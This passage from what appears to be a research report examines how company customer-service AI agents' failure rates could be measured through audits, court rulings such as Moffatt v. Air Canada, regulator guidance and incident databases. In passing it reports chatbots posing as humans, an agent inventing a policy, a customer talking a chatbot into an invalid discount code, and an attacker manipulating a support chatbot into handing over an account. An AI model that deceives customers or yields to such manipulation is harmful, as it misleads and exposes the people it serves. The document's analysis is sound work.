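The weighted rate depends heavily on the easy questions because customers ask so many of them. To estimate it most precisely with a fixed number of questions, auditors should make each type's share of the audit proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), where W is its share of real questions and p is its failure rate. Here, about 65% of the questions should involve one rule, 23% several compatible rules, and 12% rules that limit each other. Auditors measuring the failure rate should therefore ask mostly easy questions,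 though they should concentrate on hard ones if they are looking for faults.

Weighting cannot turn the municipal result into an overall error rate, because the probe contained no ordinary questions. If hard questions like those in the probe make up between 1% and 20% of what residents ask, and the assistants fail between 1% and 5% of the rest, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 14%.

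The best source for the weights is a random sample of the company's conversations, which a regulator could demand. Outsiders could instead ask a panel of customers to record every question they put to an agent for a month. The resulting weights would be rough, but better than treating every audit question as equally common. The question types also need to be specific enough, because the weighted rate can still be wrong if customers' one-rule questions are mostly about parcels and the audit's are mostly about refunds.

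### Other tests of companies' chatbots

Consumer organisations and regulators appear to have published very few systematic tests of companies' own language-model agents. Journalists have done some spot checks. Harvey and colleagues cite one in which tax-preparation chatbots from TurboTax and H&R Block gave wrong answers to simple questions about a user's filing status.

Parloa's study is much larger, with nearly 4,000 support interactions by test customers. Fewer than one in 11 chatbot sessions achieved what the tester wanted. When the automated chat failed, a transfer to human staff worked only 10% of the time. Four out of five chatbots did not disclose unprompted that they were AI-powered.

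These results are poor evidence about today's AI agents, since most of the chatbots were scripted. The success rate also depends on the goals the testers chose and whether they had real accounts and orders, which Williams does not report. A chatbot that refuses to discuss an order with someone who has none is working correctly. Parloa sells a replacement for the older systems, so it benefits from showing that they perform badly. The 10% transfer rate is still a reason for regulators to run their own tests, because testers can ask for a person without having an order and the result is easy to verify.

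Audits can also go out of date quickly. According to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, the tax agency replaced its scripted chatbot, Charlie, with a generative AI version in November 2025, a month after the Canadian auditors reported on it. The audit's result does not apply to the new version, which the agency reported was about 90% accurate in pre-release tests using its own questions.

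### Tests of ChatGPT are not tests of a shop's agent

A general assistant such as ChatGPT normally lacks a shop's private instructions, order records and refund tools, so its errors on questions about the shop's returns policy don't measure how often the shop's own agent fails.

In September 2025, Which? put 40 consumer questions to six general AI tools, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Its researchers began each run with a clean browser. Its experts reviewed 228 answers rather than 240 because Google's AI Overview appeared for only 28 of the questions. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. The scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so a score of 71% doesn't mean that 29% of answers were wrong.

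Errors by general assistants can still affect evidence about company agents. Copilot wrongly told the testers that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. A customer who believed this might complain about an airline agent's correct refusal. Other answers were too favourable to airlines and could lead customers to accept a refusal they should dispute.

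A 2026 study by Searchable, which helps businesses monitor how they appear in AI answers, has caused more direct confusion. The company asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity more than 72,000 questions about British high-street retailers and compared the answers with verified information. According to Retail Focus' *Nearly two thirds of UK high street retailers suffer from AI chatbot inaccuracies*, the chatbots stated at least one false fact about 64% of the retailers, but only one answer in 16 was false.

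The two figures are compatible because one is a share of answers and the other a share of retailers. If each answer had an independent one-in-16 chance of being false, 16 answers about a retailer would give a 64% chance of at least one false fact. Asking more questions about each retailer would push the share of affected retailers towards 100%, even if the assistants were no less accurate. Most of the errors were in facts such as postcodes, websites and brand names.

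Iceclog's *UK Retail AI Chatbots Frequently Provide Wrong Customer Information* appears to describe Searchable's study, but presents it as a test of retailers' own chatbots. It claims that nearly two-thirds of those chatbots gave inaccurate or incomplete information, and that many struggled with questions about returns and delivery. If it is the same study, that description is wrong, because Searchable did not question the retailers' chatbots.

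## What legal cases show

Courts and tribunals examine a single conversation much more closely than an audit can. Their rulings can settle what an agent told a customer and whether the company must pay for a false answer. But no ruling seems to have established how often an agent makes mistakes, and the few disputes that reach a ruling do not represent the rest well.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could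 claim the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by completing a refund form.

The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline's policy ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt did not read that page, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners. Moffatt also called the airline, and an employee quoted a reduced fare of about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could claim the reduced fare later.

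Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An employee replied three days later and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee also pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay.

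Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal basis for the claim. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own policy page |
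| The airline was negligent | It did not take reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

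Moffatt had claimed $880. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, because the reduced fares would also have carried taxes and airport charges. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

### One false answer and no failure rate

The decision establishes that Air Canada's chatbot gave one customer, Moffatt, a false account of the airline's refund policy, and that the airline was responsible. Human staff refused Moffatt's refund request, and the airline's written policy supported the refusal. Air Canada owed the money only because the chatbot had misled Moffatt, so the case is not an example of an AI agent wrongly denying a refund.

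The Air Canada case is also weak evidence about language-model agents. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when scripted chatbots were still common. If Air Canada's was scripted, an employee probably wrote the false reply, or wrote a true one that later went out of date.

Rivers did not ask how many other customers had received the same answer, because he did not need to know that to decide Moffatt's claim. Suppose 500 people asked the chatbot about bereavement fares that month. A scripted chatbot might have shown the same text to all 500, while a language model might have made the mistake five times. Moffatt's screenshot would look the same in both cases. Air Canada could have searched its logs for the reply, counted the customers who then booked a flight, and checked how many later asked for the reduced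 fare and did not get it.

The finding of negligence doesn't imply a high failure rate either, because a company whose agent gave one wrong answer in a million could lose on the same facts. Rivers cited no evidence about how the airline tested or monitored the chatbot. He relied on the contradiction between the chatbot's reply and the policy page, and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

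Air Canada's weak defence also affected the result. The airline relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not supply the relevant text. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the $380 that Moffatt remembered from the telephone call. With the same chatbot, a better-prepared airline might have paid less or even won.

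### Later rulings and enforcement

The law scholar Hedley (2024) emailed other academics about *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* five days after the decision. Hedley called the decision a low-level ruling that analysed the problem rather superficially, but expected it to be the first of many. So far there seem to be few. In June 2026, the law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reported that no similar case appeared to have been decided in the United States.

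The closest successor is a German case involving Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025, the chatbot on the company's website answered three questions about their qualifications, calling them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. Neither had completed any specialist training, and the last two specialist titles do not exist in Germany.

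A consumer association sued Aesthetify, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify had argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it using only accurate material, and that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The court held that the chatbot's answers were still the company's own commercial statements. After the association complained, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which the judges took as proof that it could control the chatbot. They added that the company could reasonably have taken those steps before launch, since prospective patients were likely to ask about the doctors' qualifications.

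The court banned the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for any future breach, and ordered the company to pay €260 towards the association's costs. The ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS.

This case is better evidence about modern agents than *Moffatt*, because the false answers appear to have come from a language model that had no false statement to copy. All three answers were wrong, but three questions on one subject aren't enough to estimate the chatbot's overall failure rate. The answers were about doctors' qualifications, so they aren't evidence about refunds. The association did not have to show that any patient had relied on the answers, so the ruling doesn't establish that anyone lost money.

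DLA Piper suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend of courts holding companies, in effect, strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. That would help customers, but it could make court cases less useful for measurement. A company that can escape liability by proving it took reasonable care has a reason to present its test results and error rates, but those figures matter much less if it is liable however careful it was. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, moves partway toward strict liability by barring companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Companies can still present evidence about causation and whether the harm was foreseeable, which could include test results.

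A Chinese court considered how careful the provider had been in a case about a general AI app. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked the app about a university, and it invented a campus. Sixth Tone reports that when Liang proved it wrong, the app promised compensation for any incorrect content and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court ruled that an AI system cannot make a binding promise on its own and that the developer had not authorised it to make one. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* reports that the provider had also met its duty of care by using common technical measures and warnings. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that neither side appealed. The ruling may not apply to a shop's agent, because the shop has given its agent the job of telling customers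 what they can claim.

Several other legal actions are easy to mistake for evidence about customer service agents:

- Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, discuss a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries.
- Italy's competition authority closed cases against three providers of general chatbots after they promised clearer warnings about false answers, according to *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on hallucination risks* (2026).
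- The US Federal Trade Commission took action against Air AI, which marketed an AI replacement for human customer service staff. As CFO Dive reports, the complaint concerned the seller's own claims about earnings and refunds, not anything an agent told a customer.

### Why so few disputes reach a ruling

Most customers who lose money because of an agent's mistake have little reason to sue. The sums are usually small, and a claim takes time and often requires a fee. Moffatt pursued a few hundred dollars for 15 months, which few people would do over a small purchase.

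A customer also needs evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot, so the airline could hardly deny what the chatbot had written. A customer who closes the chat window may have no record, and one who spoke to a voice agent probably has none unless they recorded the call. The company may have the full log, but the customer has to know to ask for it before the company deletes it.

Many disputes end privately. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on AI agents and the law of agency, recounts a Reddit post about a customer who persuaded a shop's chatbot to issue a code for an 80% discount and then paid a deposit on a large order. According to the post, the owner cancelled the order, returned the deposit and explained that the code was not valid. No court ruled on whether the shop had to honour the code. The dispute over the false login policy at Cursor also seems to have ended with a public apology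 and no court case.

In the United States, many companies' terms forbid customers from joining class actions and require them to take disputes to private arbitration, where decisions are usually not made public. California requires arbitration companies to publish basic data about consumer cases, such as the business involved and the outcome, but not whether an AI agent caused the dispute. The terms often still allow claims in small claims court, but those courts rarely publish written reasons. *Moffatt* is well known partly because the British Columbia tribunal publishes its decisions online, and an identical ruling elsewhere might have gone unnoticed.

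The legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein explained in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) why cases that reach judgment differ from those that settle. Suppose J is the sum in dispute, p_c is the customer's estimate of their chance of winning, and p_b is the business's estimate of the same chance. Going to judgment would cost the customer C_c and the business C_b. The customer will accept any offer above p_c J − C_c, and the business will pay up to p_b J + C_b. If settling costs nothing, they have no deal to make only when

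(p_c − p_b) × J > C_c + C_b.

The customer and the business go to judgment only if the amount the customer expects to win exceeds the amount the business expects to lose by more than their combined costs. For a $650 claim with combined costs of $500, their estimates of the customer's chance of winning have to be at least 77 percentage points apart. If the customer expects to win with 90% probability, the business has to put the chance below 13%. With the same costs, no disagreement over a $40 kettle would be large enough to take the case to judgment.

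The share of court cases that customers win does not measure how often an agent fails. Both sides can usually predict the result of a one-sided case, so those cases tend to settle, leaving mostly close ones for a judge. In Priest and Klein's model, if both sides have the same amount at stake and predict results fairly accurately, customers win about half of the cases that reach judgment, however many of the original disputes they deserved to win. A shop whose agent denies 1% of valid claims and one whose agent denies 10% could therefore both lose about half their cases.

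Win rates in real cases often differ from 50%, partly because the two sides rarely have the same amount at stake. A company that fears a precedent or bad publicity has more to lose than the refund. It will probably settle the claims it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Published rulings would then make its agent look better than it is.

*Moffatt* looks like an exception, since Air Canada had admitted the chatbot's words were misleading and still let the case go to a decision. The economist Gans, in *Oh Air Canada*, was surprised that a dispute with such obvious potential for bad publicity got that far. The airline had offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they did not accept. It may also have tried to settle later, but nobody outside the case knows, as the technology lawyer Barry Sookman pointed out when quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*.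 Air Canada may also have really believed it was not liable for its chatbot, which would explain a wide gap between the two sides' estimates.

The German case fits the theory better, because the association wanted more than its €260. It had asked Aesthetify to sign a promise not to repeat the claims, with a penalty for breaking it. Aesthetify fixed the chatbot but did not sign or pay. The association could then seek a ruling that would affect many other companies. Consumer associations can bring cases that no individual customer would find worthwhile. But they are likely to choose clear errors on important subjects, so their cases are not a random sample either.

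### Whether lawsuits bring out the logs

A single lawsuit could reveal far more than one customer's conversation. In many countries, a court can order a company to hand over relevant records, including other customers' chats. Lawyers for a group of customers could then count how often the agent gave the same false answer.

That did not happen in Vancouver or Hamm. When Air Canada failed to provide evidence about its fares, Rivers assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline, which let him finish a small case quickly without ordering anyone to produce records. In the German case, both sides agreed on what the chatbot had said and that it was false. The association did not accept the company's account of how the chatbot worked, but the judges did not need to settle the point because it would not have changed the result.

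Courts can order companies to hand over far more records when more money is at stake. In November 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news publishers suing it over copyright. A far smaller random sample would be enough to estimate how often a shop's agent makes mistakes. For example, if 3% of conversations contain a valid refund claim, a sample of 20,000 would include about 600 such claims. If the agent wrongly denied 3% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of wrongful denials would be roughly 1.9% to 4.7%.

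But ChatGPT is a general assistant, and the publishers wanted the conversations as evidence of copying. No lawsuit over a customer service agent seems to have produced a public failure rate. When a court orders a company to disclose its logs, the other side usually has to keep them confidential, and the case may settle before anyone presents an analysis in open court. Class actions and suits by regulators are the most likely to produce one, because the combined losses can justify the cost of reading thousands of conversations. California's AB 1609, which only public prosecutors can enforce, could lead to such a suit over access to human staff.

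### What the UK regulator expects companies to check

Regulators can also require companies to look for failures before anyone sues. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on 9 March 2026. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

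The CMA expects a business to test its agent before launch and monitor it afterwards, with a person actively checking that its decisions are correct. For refunds, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review exchanges with customers and check that each decision reflects the reason for the request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. If the agent is ignoring the company's extended returns period, for example, the CMA expects the business to correct the agent's instructions quickly.

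The CMA tells businesses to design refund agents around customers' legal rights as well as the company's own terms. A reviewer who follows the guidance should therefore catch not only policies the agent made up but also refusals based on an unlawful company rule, such as a ban on refunds for faulty sale items.

The guidance does not require businesses to publish any of this monitoring, and it sets no sample size, method for choosing conversations or acceptable failure rate. A business that read 20 refund exchanges a month could reasonably believe it was monitoring its agent, but a sample that small could easily miss a 3% rate of wrongful denials.

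Companies also have mixed incentives to measure failures carefully. A record showing that an agent denied 3% of valid claims could become evidence against the company, especially if it was slow to fix the problem. But a company that avoids checking may break the law without knowing it, and the CMA warns that the business will still be responsible.

New Zealand's Commerce Commission took a similar position on 18 November 2026. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that a business can be liable under fair trading law if its chatbot promises a refund policy the business does not offer, even if it bought the chatbot from someone else. As in the UK, the guidance explains existing law and does not create new duties.

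The CMA can demand documents from a business it is investigating, so unpublished review records could still matter in an enforcement case. Outsiders could calculate a failure rate from these records only if businesses published how many valid refund claims they reviewed, how they selected those claims and how many the agent had wrongly denied.

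## What incident databases show

Companies keep most of their review records private, so incident databases hold much of the public record of what AI agents have done wrong. These databases can show that a kind of failure has happened at least once, but not how often it happens, because they consist mostly of cases that reached the news.

### Who collects incidents and how

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to submit reports, mostly news articles. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026), 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and anonymous contributors had sent the rest. Editors decide whether each submission describes an incident, which the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines as "an alleged harm or near harm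 event to people, property, or the environment" involving an AI system. If a lawsuit or an apology follows, the editors add the report about it to the existing incident.

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes how software builds the monitor (AIM). A news service that handles more than 150,000 articles a day groups articles about the same event and passes on the groups that mention AI. Language models sort these into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a language model decides whether any of them match. But AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate entries. A customer's complaint, lawsuit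 and court victory could therefore be one incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and three in AIM.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has a wider scope. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit a case through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and the staff review it against set criteria. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on all three collections, warns that they may record related events separately.

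The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label 1,600 incidents from the AIID by risk, cause and severity (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). It adds no incidents of its own. The labels can be quite subjective. When two experts rated the severity of ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers revised one model's instructions, it agreed with the experts' joint labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the researchers revised and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on others.

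The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is by far the largest collection, with about 16,358 entries in July 2026. When Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries earlier in the year, 37% were hazards, meaning that no harm had yet occurred. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged the three collections and found 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 came only from AIM and 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC combined. Since the AIID has about 1,600 incidents, AIAAIC probably has more than a thousand that the AIID lacks.

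Nobody appears to have published a count of entries about customer service agents, and a researcher would have to read the entries to get one because the databases' labels are too broad. In mid-July 2026, two of AIM's 16 newest entries carried its "Citizen/customer service" label. One was about a visa-fraud gang in Colombia that used chatbots and cloned voices, and the other was about cyberattacks on Indian financial companies. The label also covers the OECD's *Dukaan Replaces 90% of Customer Support Staff with AI Chatbot* (2023), where the harm was to the workers who lost their jobs. The AI Incident Database's "chatbots" label includes general assistants such as ChatGPT.

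### One entry can cover one customer or thousands

Even a careful count of entries would not give the number of failures, because AIM counts each entry once, however many customers it involves. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Posing as Humans Frustrate Consumers* describes chatbots that posed as human staff, gave irrelevant replies and made it hard to reach a real person, but its summary does not give the number of companies or customers involved. The OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) concerns one passenger.

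The AIID's editors would probably not have counted the first story as an incident, because their guide normally excludes general claims that they cannot trace to identifiable events. AIM also counted the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) as a customer service incident, but the AIID's guide excludes outages unless they cause further harm, even if thousands of users report them.

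Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries in AIM for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. In the AIID, they found 12 entries for the same year, which they estimated to cover about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations. Two entries about broad patterns accounted for nearly all of these conversations.

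### How news value selects cases

An AI Incident Database entry records that the parcel company DPD disabled its customer service chatbot after the chatbot swore at a customer. Swearing attracts press coverage, but newspapers would almost certainly have ignored the chatbot if it had politely refused a $30 refund that the company owed.

The refund could qualify as an incident under the AIID's rules, which count financial loss as harm and don't require the harm to be severe. But the editors need a public source, and most customers who lose $30 won't publicize it.

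The guide normally leaves out "ordinary customer inconvenience" and treats a chatbot's wrong answer as a product error rather than an incident if nobody relied on it. The database would therefore often omit cases where a customer spends 20 minutes asking for a person and then gives up, or hears a fabricated policy and ignores it. A company measuring its agent would need to count both as failures.

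This selection can reverse the apparent importance of different failures. Suppose that in one year agents swear at customers in ten widely shared conversations and wrongly deny 100,000 refunds. If a database records half of the swearing cases and one in 50,000 of the denials, it will contain five entries about swearing and two about refunds.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that the three collections rely mostly on English-language sources and are more likely to include sudden, alarming events than harm that builds up slowly. A shop in a small country could wrongly deny refunds for years without appearing in any of them.

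Companies do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The filings are for investors, so companies would be unlikely to mention a small refund in them anyway.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of entries added in a year depends on how much people use the agents, how often the agents fail and what share of failures someone records:

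entries = conversations × failure rate × share recorded.

An increase in any of the three raises the count. In this invented example, the number of entries quadruples although the failure rate halves.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Failure rate | 2% | 1% |
| Failures | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Share recorded | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Entries | 10 | 40 |

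The failure rate in conversations about self-harm may also have fallen while reported incidents rose. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from two to 12 in the AIID and from eight to 77 in AIM. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful responses in the United States rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. By this estimate, the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%.

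These estimates are rough, because the researchers assumed that OpenAI's figures also applied to other companies' chatbots. Allowing for the uncertainty, they estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. But the example shows why a sixfold rise in entries does not imply a higher failure rate.

The number of entries could also stay flat while failures increase. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, but individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It describes underreporting as probably the much larger problem.

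The OECD also shows incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, and reports that this share has fallen. Using a share partly corrects for growth in media attention, but not for growth in use. More articles about new data centres would also lower the share, even if agents became no more reliable. In November 2024, AIM replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, a change in the count around that date may partly reflect the new method.

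To separate the three causes, researchers would need conversation counts from companies and a failure rate from random samples or from an audit repeated with the same questions. They could estimate the share of failures that gets recorded by randomly sampling failures from company logs and checking how many appear in a database. For ordinary refund denials, that share is probably close to zero, so even a large sample might only give an upper limit.

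### Estimating the cases that both lists missed

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded cases by comparing two incomplete lists, a method known as capture–recapture. Suppose one database has 200 failures by customer service agents, another has 150, and 10 appear in both. The first database therefore contains 10 of the second one's 150 cases, or 6.7%. If the second list is a fair sample of all failures, the first must contain about 6.7% of all failures too. Its 200 entries would then imply a total of

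200 × 150 / 10 = 3,000.

The two databases contain 340 different failures between them, so this leaves 2,660 that neither has recorded.

The method works only if appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other, and if every case has a similar chance of being recorded. Neither condition holds here. Both the AIID and AIM draw on news reports, so a widely covered story such as the Air Canada case is likely to enter both. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, the MIT tracker contains the same 1,600 incidents as the AIID, so the estimate is 1,600 × 1,600 / 1,600 = 1,600, which would mean that no incident had gone unrecorded.

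Failures that have no chance of entering either list are an even bigger problem. Suppose there are 30,000 failures, but only 600 reach the news. If the two databases independently record 200 and 150 of those 600, about 50 will appear in both, and the estimate will be 200 × 150 / 50 = 600. That is the correct number of failures in the news, but it leaves out the other 29,400.

Poor matching can also raise the estimate. If researchers recognised only five of the ten shared cases, they would estimate 6,000 failures instead of 3,000. Duplicate entries in AIM also make its list look longer than it is. These errors might offset some of the underestimate, but nobody could tell how much.

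The same calculation is more useful inside a company. In the coffee-ordering test described earlier, two people found defects in 15 and 9 conversations, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 conversations with defects, one more than the 16 they found between them. Both people read every conversation, so each defect had a chance of being found twice. The estimate would still be too low if some defects were hard for anyone to see.

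### Compulsory reporting

Aviation has much better data because its reporting rules are stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Business Rules* defines an accident as an event that happens between the time someone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has left it. The event must also involve death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Operators must report accidents, and analysts can divide deaths by the miles passengers travelled. The AI databases have no comparable reporting requirement and no measure of how much the systems are used.

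A failure rate can't always be calculated, even when reporting is mandatory. In the United States, medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. But some events go unreported, and the regulator often doesn't know how many times people used a device.

No AI law now in force or about to take effect seems to require companies to report ordinary customer service failures:

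- **European Union:** The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. A shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, and a wrongly refused $30 refund is not a serious incident. Authorities also have no general duty to publish the reports. The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.
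- **California:** SB 53 applies to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues describe its reporting duties as limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model.
- **New York State:** The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similarly narrow.

New York City's draft consumer rules would require businesses to log individual interactions and compile yearly totals, but not to report each wrong answer.

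Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) argue that a compulsory government database would provide first-hand, validated reports. This makes sense for rare and serious events but would work less well for refunds. A company that receives 30,000 valid claims a month and wrongly denies 3% of them would have to file 900 reports a month. A yearly total of wrongful denials, reported with the number of valid claims and the method used to find the errors, would take less work to produce and be more useful for calculating a rate.

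### What incident databases do well

Incident databases are good at recording unfamiliar kinds of failure. The AIID's guide gives the example of an attacker who manipulates a support chatbot into handing over control of an account. A company that tests only whether its agent follows the refund policy would miss this vulnerability. The AIID also records how companies respond, such as by disabling a chatbot or compensating a customer, which can help other companies prepare.

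A company can turn these entries into tests. After reading about Cursor, for example, it could check whether its own agent invents a policy to explain a technical fault. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection designed partly for this purpose. The collection records how each agent failed, and developers use the cases to write test scenarios and find gaps in existing tests.

Public incident reports often leave out details that engineers need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases mostly contain high-level information that someone has published or volunteered. An entry may show that an agent promised a refund the customer never received, but not whether the agent skipped the refund tool, the payment system rejected the request, or an employee later reversed the refund. Another company can still check its own records for refunds that were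 promised but never received, and calculate how often this happens.
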